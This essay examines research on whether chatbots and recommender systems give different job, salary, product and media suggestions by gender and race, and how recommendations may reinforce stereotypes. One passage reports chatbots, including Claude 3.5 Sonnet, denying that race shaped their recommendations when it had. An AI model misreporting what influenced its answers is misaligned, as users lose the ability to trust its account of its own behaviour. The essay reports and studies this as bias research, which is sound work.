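Spotify can work out that somebody likes true crime from the podcasts they play, but a chatbot in a new conversation may have only a request and a first name, or a remark such as "I'm a woman of 35". If Maria and Michael send the same message and the chatbot suggests nursing to her and engineering to him, it is applying a generalisation about women and men to two individuals, because their requests were identical and it has no record of what either has done.

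The Chinese job boards did something similar when they recommended different adverts to new profiles that differed only in gender and name. A chatbot doesn't need a gender field, because its language model first learns to continue text and so picks up which words tend to follow which names. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined Apertus-8B, a small model without chat training, by having it complete a sentence about what a named graduate wants to become. Nurse and teacher were prominent for names such as Lisa, and soccer player and musician for names such as Robert, but lawyer was split almost evenly between female names (49%) and male names (51%).

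### Fairness towards the person asking

An early test, *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), found that ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA consistently suggested low-paying jobs for Mexican workers and tended to suggest secretarial work to women. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then published a much larger study of its own models, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). It defines *first-person fairness* as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people a system assesses, such as loan applicants. ChatGPT's memory feature could store personal details, and at the time ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

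The researchers took the first messages of real conversations and generated answers as if the user had a typically female or male name. Changing only the name tests counterfactual fairness. A second language model, which was not told which answer went with which name, then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. Its judgments closely matched people's on gender, but less well on race.

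Chatbots' answers vary at random, so a single pair proves little. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that reverse a stereotype from those that fit it:

$$h = h_F - h_R$$

One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If half of the answers to each gender are about education, then in 25% of random pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens, so $h$ is zero. If 60% of answers to women and 40% of answers to men are about education, the figures are 36% and 16%, and $h$ is 20%, assuming the judge counts every such pair. ChatGPT's actual answers varied with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

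For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across a random sample of English requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where the oldest model's rate exceeded 2%. The later training stage, in which developers reward preferred answers, made the biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality.

These results are reassuring about overt stereotyping, but the average is lowered by the many requests that give little opportunity for it, such as doing a sum or fixing a bug in some code. The measure also depends on whether a pair of answers looks harmful. A suggested salary that is a few thousand dollars lower might not look harmful, although it could matter more than a stereotyped story. Later studies have concentrated on requests where a difference could disadvantage the user.

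### Products for fifteen groups

In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to imagine recommending products to a particular group, such as Asian women or Black men. They collected 15 answers for each of the 15 combinations of five racial groups and three genders, 225 in all. Each answer listed ten types of product, without brand names, and gave two sentences on why the group would need or benefit from each.

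To find words that distinguish one group's products from another's, they used a method called Marked Words. Let $c_s$ be the number of times a word appears in group $s$'s lists, $C_s$ the total number of words there, and $\alpha$ the word's share of both groups' lists together. With $u$ as the comparison group, White people or men, the method computes

$$\ell = \log\frac{c_s+\alpha}{(C_s-c_s)+(1-\alpha)} - \log\frac{c_u+\alpha}{(C_u-c_u)+(1-\alpha)}$$

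and divides $\ell$ by its estimated standard error to get a $z$-score. If "facial" accounts for 20 of 200 words in one group's lists and 5 of 200 in the other's, $z$ is about 2.9, above the threshold of 1.96.

The distinctive words for Black people included "hair", "oil", "beard" and "lotion". Those for Asian people included "facial", "cream", "tea" and "rice", and those for White people included "headphones" and "smartwatch". No word was distinctive for Latino people. The most distinctive word for nonbinary people was "inclusive".

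The article's table and text contradict each other on the results for women and men. The table lists "electric", "shaver", "smartwatch" and "Bluetooth" for men and nothing for women, while the text lists "headphones" and "smartwatches" for women and nothing for men. The table is probably right, because the words the text gives for women are the ones the table lists for White people. Under another method, the recommendations for women included more rugs and fragrance, and those for men included more sneakers and mats.

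It is hard to tell how large the differences are from a $z$-score, which shows how unlikely a difference is to be chance, not how many of the ten products differ. Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the group from the answers, after removing pronouns and words such as "Asian". It was right 98% of the time for race and 70% for gender, where guessing would score about 50%. But the classifier also read GPT-4o's explanations of why that group in particular needed the product.

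That instruction is the study's main weakness. Someone who asks what Asian women need, and why, is asking for a generalisation, and a chatbot that gave every group the same list would arguably ignore the question. The study doesn't show what happens when a user called Mei asks for a birthday present. It also tested only one model, now an old one, and didn't compare the lists with what people buy. Recommending hair oil to Black customers could be a stereotype or a sensible response to hair that mainstream products don't suit well.

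### Job titles and salaries

Job suggestions also need a check for randomness. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models 2,484 CVs in female and male versions with the same work history, education and skills. The models played a recruiter and suggested ten job titles for each candidate. To compare the top five titles for the two versions, $A$ and $B$, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

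$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of five that share three titles score $3/7$, or 0.43. The averages ran from 0.13 to 0.37, so the lists for women and men had little overlap. At least for GPT-4o-mini, most of the difference was probably noise. In a small check of that model with eight CVs, two answers to the same prompt scored 0.52, and answers for a woman and a man scored 0.53.

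The first title for the male version was still managerial slightly more often, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. This difference may not be due to gender alone, because the male CVs also contained phrases such as "senior manager", which the researchers had added to imitate the way people describe men.

Salary estimates showed a more consistent gap, averaging 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every model. The researchers then held the descriptive phrases fixed on 300 of the CVs and changed only the name, title and pronouns. In the ordinary recruiter role, estimates for the male versions were still 1.2% to 1.5% higher in three of the four models, with no significant difference in GPT-4o-mini.

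These were a recruiter's estimates, and most of the models were old. Advice to the job seeker is closer to a recommendation. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues had users state their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and ask what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only a tenth of the comparisons were between women and men, so the total is better evidence about ethnicity and migration than about gender. In another task, the models marked users' quiz answers. Wherever the results for women and men differed significantly, the models accepted women's answers more often, even wrong ones, so the direction of a bias can evidently change with the task.

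*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The first test used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice that stated the user's gender, age and occupation. On average, the models suggested salaries $2,408 higher to men than to women. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement.

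A second experiment indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. It sent 80,000 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same qualifications and experience for women and men. All four models recommended higher salaries to men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, so an average across models means little. The models also ranked 25 terms to negotiate. In the table, a number above 1 means the term tended to rank higher for women.

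| Term to negotiate | Odds of a higher ranking, women relative to men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Shares in the company | 0.61 |

Only one term, wellness programmes, showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The models' priorities for women and men followed these associations closely, with a correlation of −0.71 (negative only because of how the scales run).

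This is strong evidence that the tested models varied their advice with gender, since nothing else about the users changed systematically. It doesn't show what users did with the advice, and newer models may behave differently. But a user is unlikely to notice the problem. Advising a woman to ask for flexible hours seems reasonable, and she doesn't see what the same chatbot told a man.

### When the same answer is wrong

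Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied college majors, argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it is often a mistake for a chatbot to ignore gender and ethnicity. For example, the military draft in the United States applies only to men, so a chatbot that tells a woman and a man the same thing about it misinforms one of them. Of 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models, 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

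*Difference awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish between groups when it should. The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each set, half the questions call for a distinction and half don't. Four sets test facts. One question asks which headwear a shop that bans hats might forbid at work. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law makes employers accommodate religious practice. The other four sets test value judgements, such as whether an occupation should try harder to recruit Black Americans. Someone who rejects the values behind a set can leave it out.

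There are two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 where there is no relevant difference. It picks the right group in 600 of the first set and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second. Its difference awareness is $600/1{,}000 = 0.6$, the share of the first set it gets right. Picking the wrong group and saying there is no difference both count as errors there. Its *contextual awareness* is $600/(600 + 200) = 0.75$, the number of right picks divided by the sum of those picks and the 200 from the second set. This score falls when a model draws distinctions it shouldn't.

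Ten models from 2024 were tested. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, which scored 0.95 or more on older fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to distinguish between groups also led them to do so where they shouldn't.

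The exact scores should be treated with some caution because they can change greatly with the prompt. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), a small Llama model's contextual awareness score on one set of questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.89 depending on the prompt. Better prompting may also recover some of the missing ability. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested a method based on two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one for treating people equally and one for treating them differently. On the value questions, the method did best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

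Treating all users the same can also favour one group, even when no group is mentioned. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked chatbots to recommend American universities and neighbourhoods. When users revealed nothing about race, the recommendations were close to those for users who said they were White. A Black student who wanted a historically Black college had to say more to get a suitable list. *Contaminated Collaboration* similarly found that, in career essays, a chatbot with neutral instructions gave women and men the same male-leaning default.

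### Clothes, cancer screening and careers

When Michael asks a chatbot what to wear to a friend's wedding and has said he is a man, suggesting suits first saves him time, because shops cut and sort most formal clothes by gender. A wrong guess wastes a few seconds. If Maria asks the same question and says she prefers suits, the chatbot should follow her preference instead of guessing from her gender. A name alone is a weaker basis for a guess, since Michael may be asking on behalf of his wife.

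Next, both say they are 50 and ask which cancer screening to discuss with a doctor. Bowel screening is relevant to both. Cervical screening matters only to people with a cervix and prostate testing only to people with a prostate, so an answer that left out either would omit a test relevant to some users. Stated gender is good but imperfect evidence of anatomy, and a name is weaker evidence. Michael, for example, may be a transgender man who still has a cervix. A chatbot that knows only the name can list all the tests and say who each one is for. This adds a line or two, but leaving out a relevant test could have serious consequences.

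Then both write that they like maths and working in a team, and ask about careers. Gender doesn't determine who can do any of the likely jobs, and the message contains better evidence of what each of them would enjoy. Women's and men's interests differ a lot on average, but they overlap so much that gender is a poor guide to what one person would like. Some models nevertheless gave more weight to the user's group than to what the user had told them. In *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Llama and Gemma models steered men towards engineering degrees. Women and transgender users still got many social policy courses when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background.

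Whether gender is relevant depends on more than the subject of the request. If Maria asks how to pay for an engineering degree, a chatbot should mention scholarships for women, because eligibility depends on gender. As with the draft and the cervix, that fact doesn't depend on the user's tastes. In the career question, gender is linked to the answer only through average tastes, which Maria may not share.

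Users can also make a cue relevant by asking the chatbot to consider it. Some of the requests that Kantharuban and colleagues sent included the words "keep in mind, I am Black", which reads as an invitation to take race into account. Others only hinted at race, for instance by mentioning an organisation where the user volunteered, and didn't ask the chatbot to consider it. The chatbots changed their recommendations in response to these hints too, though by less.

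### A group average as a first guess

There is a reasonable case for using the group average when a recommender has no other information about someone. If more women than men want flexible hours, listing jobs with flexible hours first for women will please more people than a random order. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that demographic personalisation could be justified in some contexts because it raises users' expected benefit, but they also point out that a name doesn't reliably reveal who somebody is.

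Born and colleagues reject the defence even if the averages are right. Applying group averages to people who have revealed nothing about their preferences is what economists call statistical discrimination, and it conflicts with people's moral claim to be treated as individuals. They also cite research in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more similar once people saw the long-term cost in pay. If so, a chatbot that tells women to put flexibility first may be wrong about what many of them would choose with full information.

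It is also unclear whether the models' guesses are accurate. Born and colleagues compared the advice with what people associate with caregivers and breadwinners, not with what women and men want. Different models make opposite guesses, which can't both match the real average. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini most often made men teachers, while Llama 3.1 70B most often made women teachers.

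Differences in preferences can't justify advising women to ask for lower salaries, since there is no reason to think that women want less money for the same work. A lower figure could accurately predict what employers will offer a woman, but then the chatbot passes their discrimination on to her as advice. If employers do react badly to women who ask for more, it would be more useful to warn her and let her decide.

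A chatbot also has less need to guess than an advertising system, because it can ask. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men would put flexible hours above higher pay. Guessing from gender is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the chatbot asks, and people's answers match their real priority 90% of the time. Bayes' rule combines the first guess with the answer:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

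If a woman answers "flexible hours", the probability that this is her priority rises from 60% to 93%. For a man who gives the same answer, it rises from 40% to 86%. This one question narrows the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 7, and a chatbot that ignored gender and relied only on the answers would be right 90% of the time for both women and men.

Answering questions takes time, and few people want to do it before getting a gift idea. For requests like that, a wider range of suggestions is often better. Wang and colleagues give the example of translation software, which can translate a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and let the user choose. A chatbot could likewise suggest both flexible hours and company shares to everyone who asks about negotiation. But one suggestion still has to come first, and people may stop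 reading early, so for a decision as important as a job offer it makes sense to ask questions as well.

Asking the chatbot whether it used a personal detail is much less reliable. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots often said no when it had. Even when Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied this, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were 17% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when users revealed nothing about race. The researchers want chatbots to disclose when they have inferred a user's identity and to let the user control how they use that information. Until then, a user can send the same request under another name and compare the answers, several times if possible, since two answers may differ by chance.

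## Whether recommendations strengthen the patterns they follow

If Maria asks a chatbot for career ideas and it suggests nursing, a critic may say that it reinforces a stereotype. People use "reinforce" for at least three different claims. A system may *exaggerate* a pattern in its data, for example by giving people whose listening is 75% music by men recommendations that are 80% men. The gap may also *widen* with use, as the service retrains on what people played and the 80% becomes 90%. Or the recommendations may *influence* people, who come to think that men make better music, or who pick men's records even when choosing without software.

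None of these claims implies the others. A service could copy its listeners' tastes exactly and still influence them by showing them the pattern every day. If users ignore a service's recommendations, it could badly exaggerate their tastes without changing them.

### Exaggeration in books and music

Some film algorithms exaggerate what women and men like, and others don't. Results for books are also mixed. In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) compared the authors people read with the authors that algorithms recommended to them. They sampled 1,000 people from the records of each of three sites, Amazon and the reader sites BookCrossing and GoodReads, and each algorithm recommended 50 books to each person.

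The table gives the average share of women among authors whose gender the researchers knew. These algorithms used only whether someone had rated or saved a book, not the score they gave it.

| | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own books | 39% | 41% | 45% |
| Matching by similar readers | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Matching by similar books | 37% | 45% | 49% |
| Matrix factorisation | 40% | 41% | 44% |
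| Matrix factorisation trained to rank | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Matching by similar books moved the lists towards women on two sites and towards men on the third. The other methods stayed within three percentage points of what people already read. Algorithms that used the scores leaned further towards men. On GoodReads, matching by similar readers then cut women's share from 45% to 36%, but that version was so inaccurate that no bookseller would want it. (Ekstrand and Kluver meant a later version to replace this preprint, so the exact figures may have changed.)

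An average can stay the same while individual readers get very different treatment. Ekstrand and Kluver therefore also modelled each reader separately:

$$\text{logit}(\bar{\theta}) = b + s\,\text{logit}(\theta) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of women among the authors a person reads, $\bar{\theta}$ is their share among the authors recommended to that person, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. With $s = 1$ and $b = 0$, the recommendations match each reader's balance, apart from the random variation $\varepsilon$. An $s$ above 1 exaggerates every reader's leaning, and an $s$ below 1 moves everyone's recommendations towards a common mix. With $s = 0.5$, somebody who reads 80% women (odds of 4 to 1) gets recommendations that are 67% women (odds of 2 to 1). Most of the algorithms in the table had an $s$ above 0.5, so they followed individual readers fairly closely. The algorithms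 that used scores had a small $s$ and a negative $b$, so even a reader with balanced tastes was recommended more men than women.

Whether any of this counts as exaggeration depends on what the recommendations are compared with. Women wrote 23% of the books in the Library of Congress whose author's gender is on record. A list with 40% of its books by women favours women compared with that catalogue, roughly matches what Amazon's customers read, and favours men compared with an even split. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to say which comparison is right.

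They also tried forcing an even split. Their software went down the ranking and took the next book that didn't make the list less balanced. For the algorithms in the table, this reduced accuracy by between 2% and 8%, while matching each reader's own balance reduced it by at most 4%. A true even split may reduce accuracy more, because the rule let through every book whose author's gender was unknown. On Amazon, the author's gender was unknown for about 70% of the books.

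Studies of music recommendation have reached conflicting answers using listening records from the same site, Last.fm. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, tested four algorithms on two sets of these records. About 82% of the artists were men or mostly male bands. Measured by bias disparity, all four algorithms recommended a larger share of male artists to both female and male listeners than those listeners had played. When the researchers kept only listeners who mostly played women, the algorithms recommended a larger share of female artists than those listeners had played. This suggests that the algorithms amplify a strong preference for artists of either gender, though the second test had only 100 listeners in one dataset and 400 in the other.

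In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) applied a form of matrix factorisation to the same two collections. In the larger one, the share of women barely changed, from 25.3% of the artists people had played to 25.4% of those recommended.

The studies probably disagree partly because Ferraro and colleagues left out bands. The most popular male acts on Last.fm were mostly bands, such as Radiohead and the Beatles, while the most popular women were mostly solo singers. So a list of the most popular artists leaned heavily towards men in Shakespeare and colleagues' study, but gave women 32% of the places in Ferraro and colleagues' study, more than their share of listening. Shakespeare and colleagues also had the software pick five artists out of ten that the listener had already played. This tests which familiar artists the software ranks highest, but provides little evidence about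 how it recommends new music.

Some recommender systems exaggerate the group differences they follow, some don't, and some reduce them. The French job recommender MUSE, for example, narrowed some of the gaps in people's own applications.

### Twenty rounds of simulated listening

Evidence that gaps widen with use comes largely from simulations, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial service and watch what happens. Ferraro and colleagues based their simulation on a request from nine musicians they interviewed, seven of them men. The musicians generally disliked steering listeners towards particular genres, but all nine wanted platforms to promote music by women. One suggested doing this gradually, since listeners might otherwise resent the change and leave.

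The researchers then found that, counting from zero, the first man appeared at position 0.6 in the recommendations on average and the first woman at 6.8. Differences in listeners' taste can produce much of this gap even if the software doesn't push women down the list. Suppose half of all listeners get long lists with 10% women and the other half get lists with 40%, all in random order. Women's average share is 25%, as on Last.fm. The first woman appears at position 9 on average for the first half and 1.5 for the second, or about 5 overall.

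Ferraro and colleagues moved every male artist down $\lambda$ places in the recommendation rankings to give women more exposure. In each of 20 rounds, every simulated listener played all ten recommended artists, and the software retrained on the listening data with those plays added.

| Places each man moves down | Women's share, compared with current listening | Loss of accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|
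| 7 | almost 2 points higher | 4.9% |
| 20 | over 6 points higher | 15.0% |

The lists needed less re-ranking as the rounds went on, because the retrained software had begun to recommend more women by itself. Ferraro and colleagues take this as a sign that re-ranking can break the feedback loop, but the result seems almost inevitable when every listener plays everything on the list.

A small calculation shows how much hangs on that assumption. Let $d_t$ be men's lead over an even split in round $t$, so that $d_0$ is 25 points if people play 75% men. The software recommends a lead of $k\,d_t$, which exaggerates if $k$ is above 1. People follow the recommendations for a share $c$ of their listening and their original taste for the rest:

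$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_0 + c\,k\,d_t$$

When $k = 1.1$, the software mildly exaggerates men's lead. If listeners play only what it recommends ($c = 1$), that lead grows by a tenth each round, and after eight rounds they hear no women. If they follow it for 30% of their listening, men's share rises only from 75% to 76% and stays there. Assuming $c = 1$ exaggerates the effect of a correction just as much. With a correction that sets $k$ at 0.8, listeners who play only recommendations reach a nearly even split within 20 rounds, while those who follow the software 30% of the time still play 73% men. If the software copies listening exactly ($k = 1$), men's share stays the same for any value of $c$.

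Real listeners fall somewhere in between, and they also skip songs. A simulation that doesn't measure $c$ on a real service can show that widening is possible, but not how large it is. Tan and colleagues' simulation of YouTube users has the same problem, because the users' interests grow whenever a recommendation matches them.

*Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems* (Goodarzi and Canbaz, 2025) uses a system-dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that build up and drain away over time, to simulate 100 days. In the simulation, bias grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Doubling the bias from developers' choices about data and design reduced recommendation quality more than doubling users' bias did.

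Both results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the equations. In the basic run, bias is added every day and never removed, so the total can only rise. Developers' bias feeds into that total but users' bias never does, which tilts any comparison towards developers' bias. Goodarzi and Canbaz call the model conceptual and plan to fit it to a retailer's data later. They set most of the biases to 1, left out wider society, and included no variable for gender. The model is a reasonable sketch of how a loop might work, but it offers no evidence that fashion sites make women's and men's recommendations diverge.

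None of these models can show whether recommendations change people's own tastes, either. The calculation above keeps listeners' taste fixed at $d_0$. If months of recommendations shifted that taste, the gap would remain even after someone fixed the software. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments on people.

### What pictures do to people's beliefs

Most of the relevant experiments use image search. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google image results for 45 occupations with employment figures. Women were slightly underrepresented in the images on average, and the difference was large in a few jobs. Langston (2015) reported in a university press release that women made up 27% of American chief executives but 11% of the top 100 images for "CEO".

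Kay and colleagues also found that changing the mix of women and men in the results changed people's estimates of who does a job. Later accounts differ on the size of this effect. *Representativeness and face-ism*, an article on bias in image search, reports a shift of about 7% in the perceived distribution. According to Labroots' *Google Image Search Results Can Shift Gender Bias*, the images determined 7% of a person's later opinion. Suppose somebody guesses that 30% of the people in a job are women, then sees pictures in which 70% are. If the pictures determine 7% of the new estimate, it is $0.93 \times 30 + 0.07 \times 70 = 32.8\%$. If the estimate instead shifts by seven percentage points, it is 37%. The effect is modest either way, and Munson claimed it only "at least in the short term".

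Larger effects appear when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" from dozens of countries. The results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality. They also showed 130 Americans mock search results for four obscure trades, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gems). The results for each trade were randomly assigned to show either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of men and women.

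Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly guessed that a man would do these jobs. After the balanced pictures, 58% of answers named a woman as the more likely worker, compared with 31% after the male-heavy ones. Participants then saw photographs of a woman and a man and chose one of them for a job in the trade. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after balanced pictures. In a statistical analysis, the change in beliefs accounted for roughly two-thirds of that difference.

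In this experiment, the male-heavy pictures left the existing assumption about where it was, and the balanced pictures removed it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, male-heavy pictures strengthened the assumption, and pictures with 70% women reversed it. In a third, with 128 people, the pictures had the same effect on beliefs and a similar effect on hiring choices.

This is good evidence that pictures can set people's expectations about a job, at least for a few minutes. But people are easy to influence in this case, because someone who has never heard of a peruker has only the pictures to go on. If nine in ten show men, it is sensible to conclude that most perukers are men. Hiring on that basis is unfair, but the participants had no information about qualifications, which recruiters usually have.

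The effect is much smaller for familiar jobs. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to look up 22 occupations, such as programmer, poet and nurse practitioner. One group searched for pictures on Google Images and another for written descriptions on Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples. After each search, people used a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male) to mark which gender they associated with an occupation.

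People who had searched for pictures gave answers 0.06 further from the middle than either of the other groups, or 3% of the slider's length. The difference was far larger for some jobs. People rated "model" at −0.32 after reading about it and −0.62 after looking for a picture. The researchers had found the same effect in an earlier study of nearly the same design, so the effect is probably real. But people moved the slider immediately after choosing a picture, so part of the difference may only reflect what was fresh in their minds.

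Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories, here men with science and women with the arts. The picture group showed a stronger association than the control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale, but not significantly stronger than the text group. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly above the control group. Stanford University's *Online images speak louder than words when it comes to gender stereotypes* (2024) quotes Guilbeault calling the effect "not a flash in the pan". The research article calls the implicit results only suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. Only this test was repeated after three days, so it is unknown how long the change on the slider lasted.

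Newer experiments give less reason to expect a lasting effect. For *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), Sim, Brigham and colleagues had 1,881 people try what looked like an image generator. It showed four pictures for each of 12 occupations, and the researchers controlled how many were of women. An implicit association test then measured how strongly people linked men with brilliance.

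| Average score (higher means a stronger link) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All pictures fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All pictures contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures didn't raise the score. In the first study, pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score. In the second, people who saw these pictures scored significantly lower than people who saw no pictures (0.18), but not significantly lower than people who saw only objects. In the third, the effect disappeared. People's stated beliefs about brilliance didn't change.

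This study used pictures from a different kind of system and tested a different stereotype, so it isn't a strict replication of Guilbeault and colleagues. Sim and colleagues suggest that a short session may not be enough to strengthen an already strong association. They also found that more frequent users of image generators hold more sexist views, but that could be because of who uses them. Together, the experiments show that pictures affect what people say about a job straight afterwards, especially when the job is new to them, but it is doubtful that the change lasts.

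### From image searches to recommendations

Even if image search had a lasting effect, that wouldn't show that recommendations have one too. Someone who searches for "engineer" and sees a page of men gets an impression of engineers, accurate or not. A woman whose job board never shows her an engineering vacancy sees no engineers of either sex, and she can't tell that there is a pattern because she doesn't see what the board shows men. If the missing adverts influence her, it must be in another way, perhaps because the jobs she sees every week come to feel like the normal ones for her.

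The outcomes differ too. Participants in the image experiments judged who does a job or who should get it, but none were asked whether they would want it themselves. Recommendations could have a weaker effect than the images because a list of vacancies contains no faces, or a stronger one because people see such lists hundreds of times. Vlasceanu and Amodio expect the effects of repeated exposure to add up, but each of their participants saw the pictures only once.

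The closest real-world evidence comes from Xiamen, where removing gender requests from job adverts changed who applied almost immediately. This shows that a job board can affect people's choices, but an advert asking for men is a much more obvious signal than not being shown an advert.

A large job board could test the claim directly by randomly assigning new users to either its usual ranking or one that shows the same mix of jobs to women and men with the same qualifications and stated wishes. After a year, everyone would get the second ranking for a month.

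If the board retrained one model on data from all users, each group's behaviour would affect the other group's recommendations, and the two sets of recommendations would become more alike. The board would therefore have to train separate models on separate data, preferably several for each ranking, since two models can diverge by chance.

Such an experiment would separate the three meanings of "reinforce". The board could detect exaggeration by comparing each person's first recommendations with what that person typed into the search box. If the difference between the two grew over the year, that would show widening. To measure influence, the board would compare the groups' searches in the final month, when both saw the same kind of list. If women who had spent a year with the usual ranking still searched for fewer technical jobs than women in the other group, the earlier lists had affected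 their searches. Some of that effect could come from new work experience, so researchers should also ask people which jobs they would consider and what share of the people in those jobs they think are women.

It would take many users. Suppose 10% of women with the usual ranking search for a technical job in the final month, and the board wants to detect a rise to 11%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

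$$n = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.098)}{0.01^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

women, and more if many leave during the year or the separate models behave differently. That is feasible, since about 50,000 job seekers joined the French trials of recommendation algorithms. Nobody would get a worse service than the board already provides, unless the second ranking turned out to be less useful.

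The answer would also affect how much anyone can rely on clicks. If the two groups searched alike in the final month, the usual ranking changed what women applied for only while it was in use, and changing the ranking would be enough to undo the damage. If they still differed, the board's own earlier recommendations would have produced some of what it records as women's preferences.

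## What makes following a stereotype wrong

Facebook's software may well predict correctly that women click less often than men on adverts for mechanics, and the film algorithms that gave women more romances were probably accurate about women's average taste. A critic therefore has to explain how acting on a generalisation can be wrong even when it is accurate on average.

In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), US Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether an accurate generalisation can be a stereotype. The philosopher Erin Beeghly uses the case in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* to show why the question matters. American law gave citizenship almost automatically to a child born abroad to an unmarried American mother, but an unmarried American father had to prove paternity and promise financial support before the child turned 18. The government argued that mothers are more likely to form close bonds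 with their children. Nguyen's American father had raised him in Texas from the age of six but filed the papers too late, so Nguyen lost his claim to citizenship. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought that a true and justified generalisation was not a stereotype. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that stereotypes "may hold true for many, even most, individuals".

Philosophers disagree about the definition along the same lines. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold so rigidly that counter-evidence hardly changes them. Blum accepts that many comparisons between groups are true, but denies that they give a stereotype a "kernel of truth". Even if women watch more romances than men, it doesn't follow that most women like romances, as the stereotype "women like romances" suggests. Beeghly defines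 stereotyping more broadly, as judging a person by group membership, whether or not the generalisation is true.

A recommender with accurate, regularly updated predictions doesn't stereotype anyone in Blum's sense, but in Beeghly's sense it does so whenever it relies on gender, though this may not be wrong. The two views are closer than they look, because Blum agrees that people can misuse a true generalisation. Blum notes that Latino students had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. A teacher shouldn't treat a Latino student as a likely drop-out, but might reasonably use the same statistic as a reason to watch for early signs of trouble and step in sooner. A job board that knows few women apply to be mechanics could use that fact to show women more of these jobs. Beeghly's definition suits recommenders better, because under it an operator can't end the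 discussion by proving that its predictions are accurate.

### If only the consequences count

Some philosophers think generalising about people is not wrong in itself. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes Richard Arneson's view that there is "nothing morally untoward" about responding to people on the basis of statistical indicators. Frederick Schauer, whom Blum discusses, defends a rule that makes pilots retire at 60. Some older pilots fly as well as younger ones, so the rule treats them worse than their skills deserve, but it rests on a sound link between age and skill.

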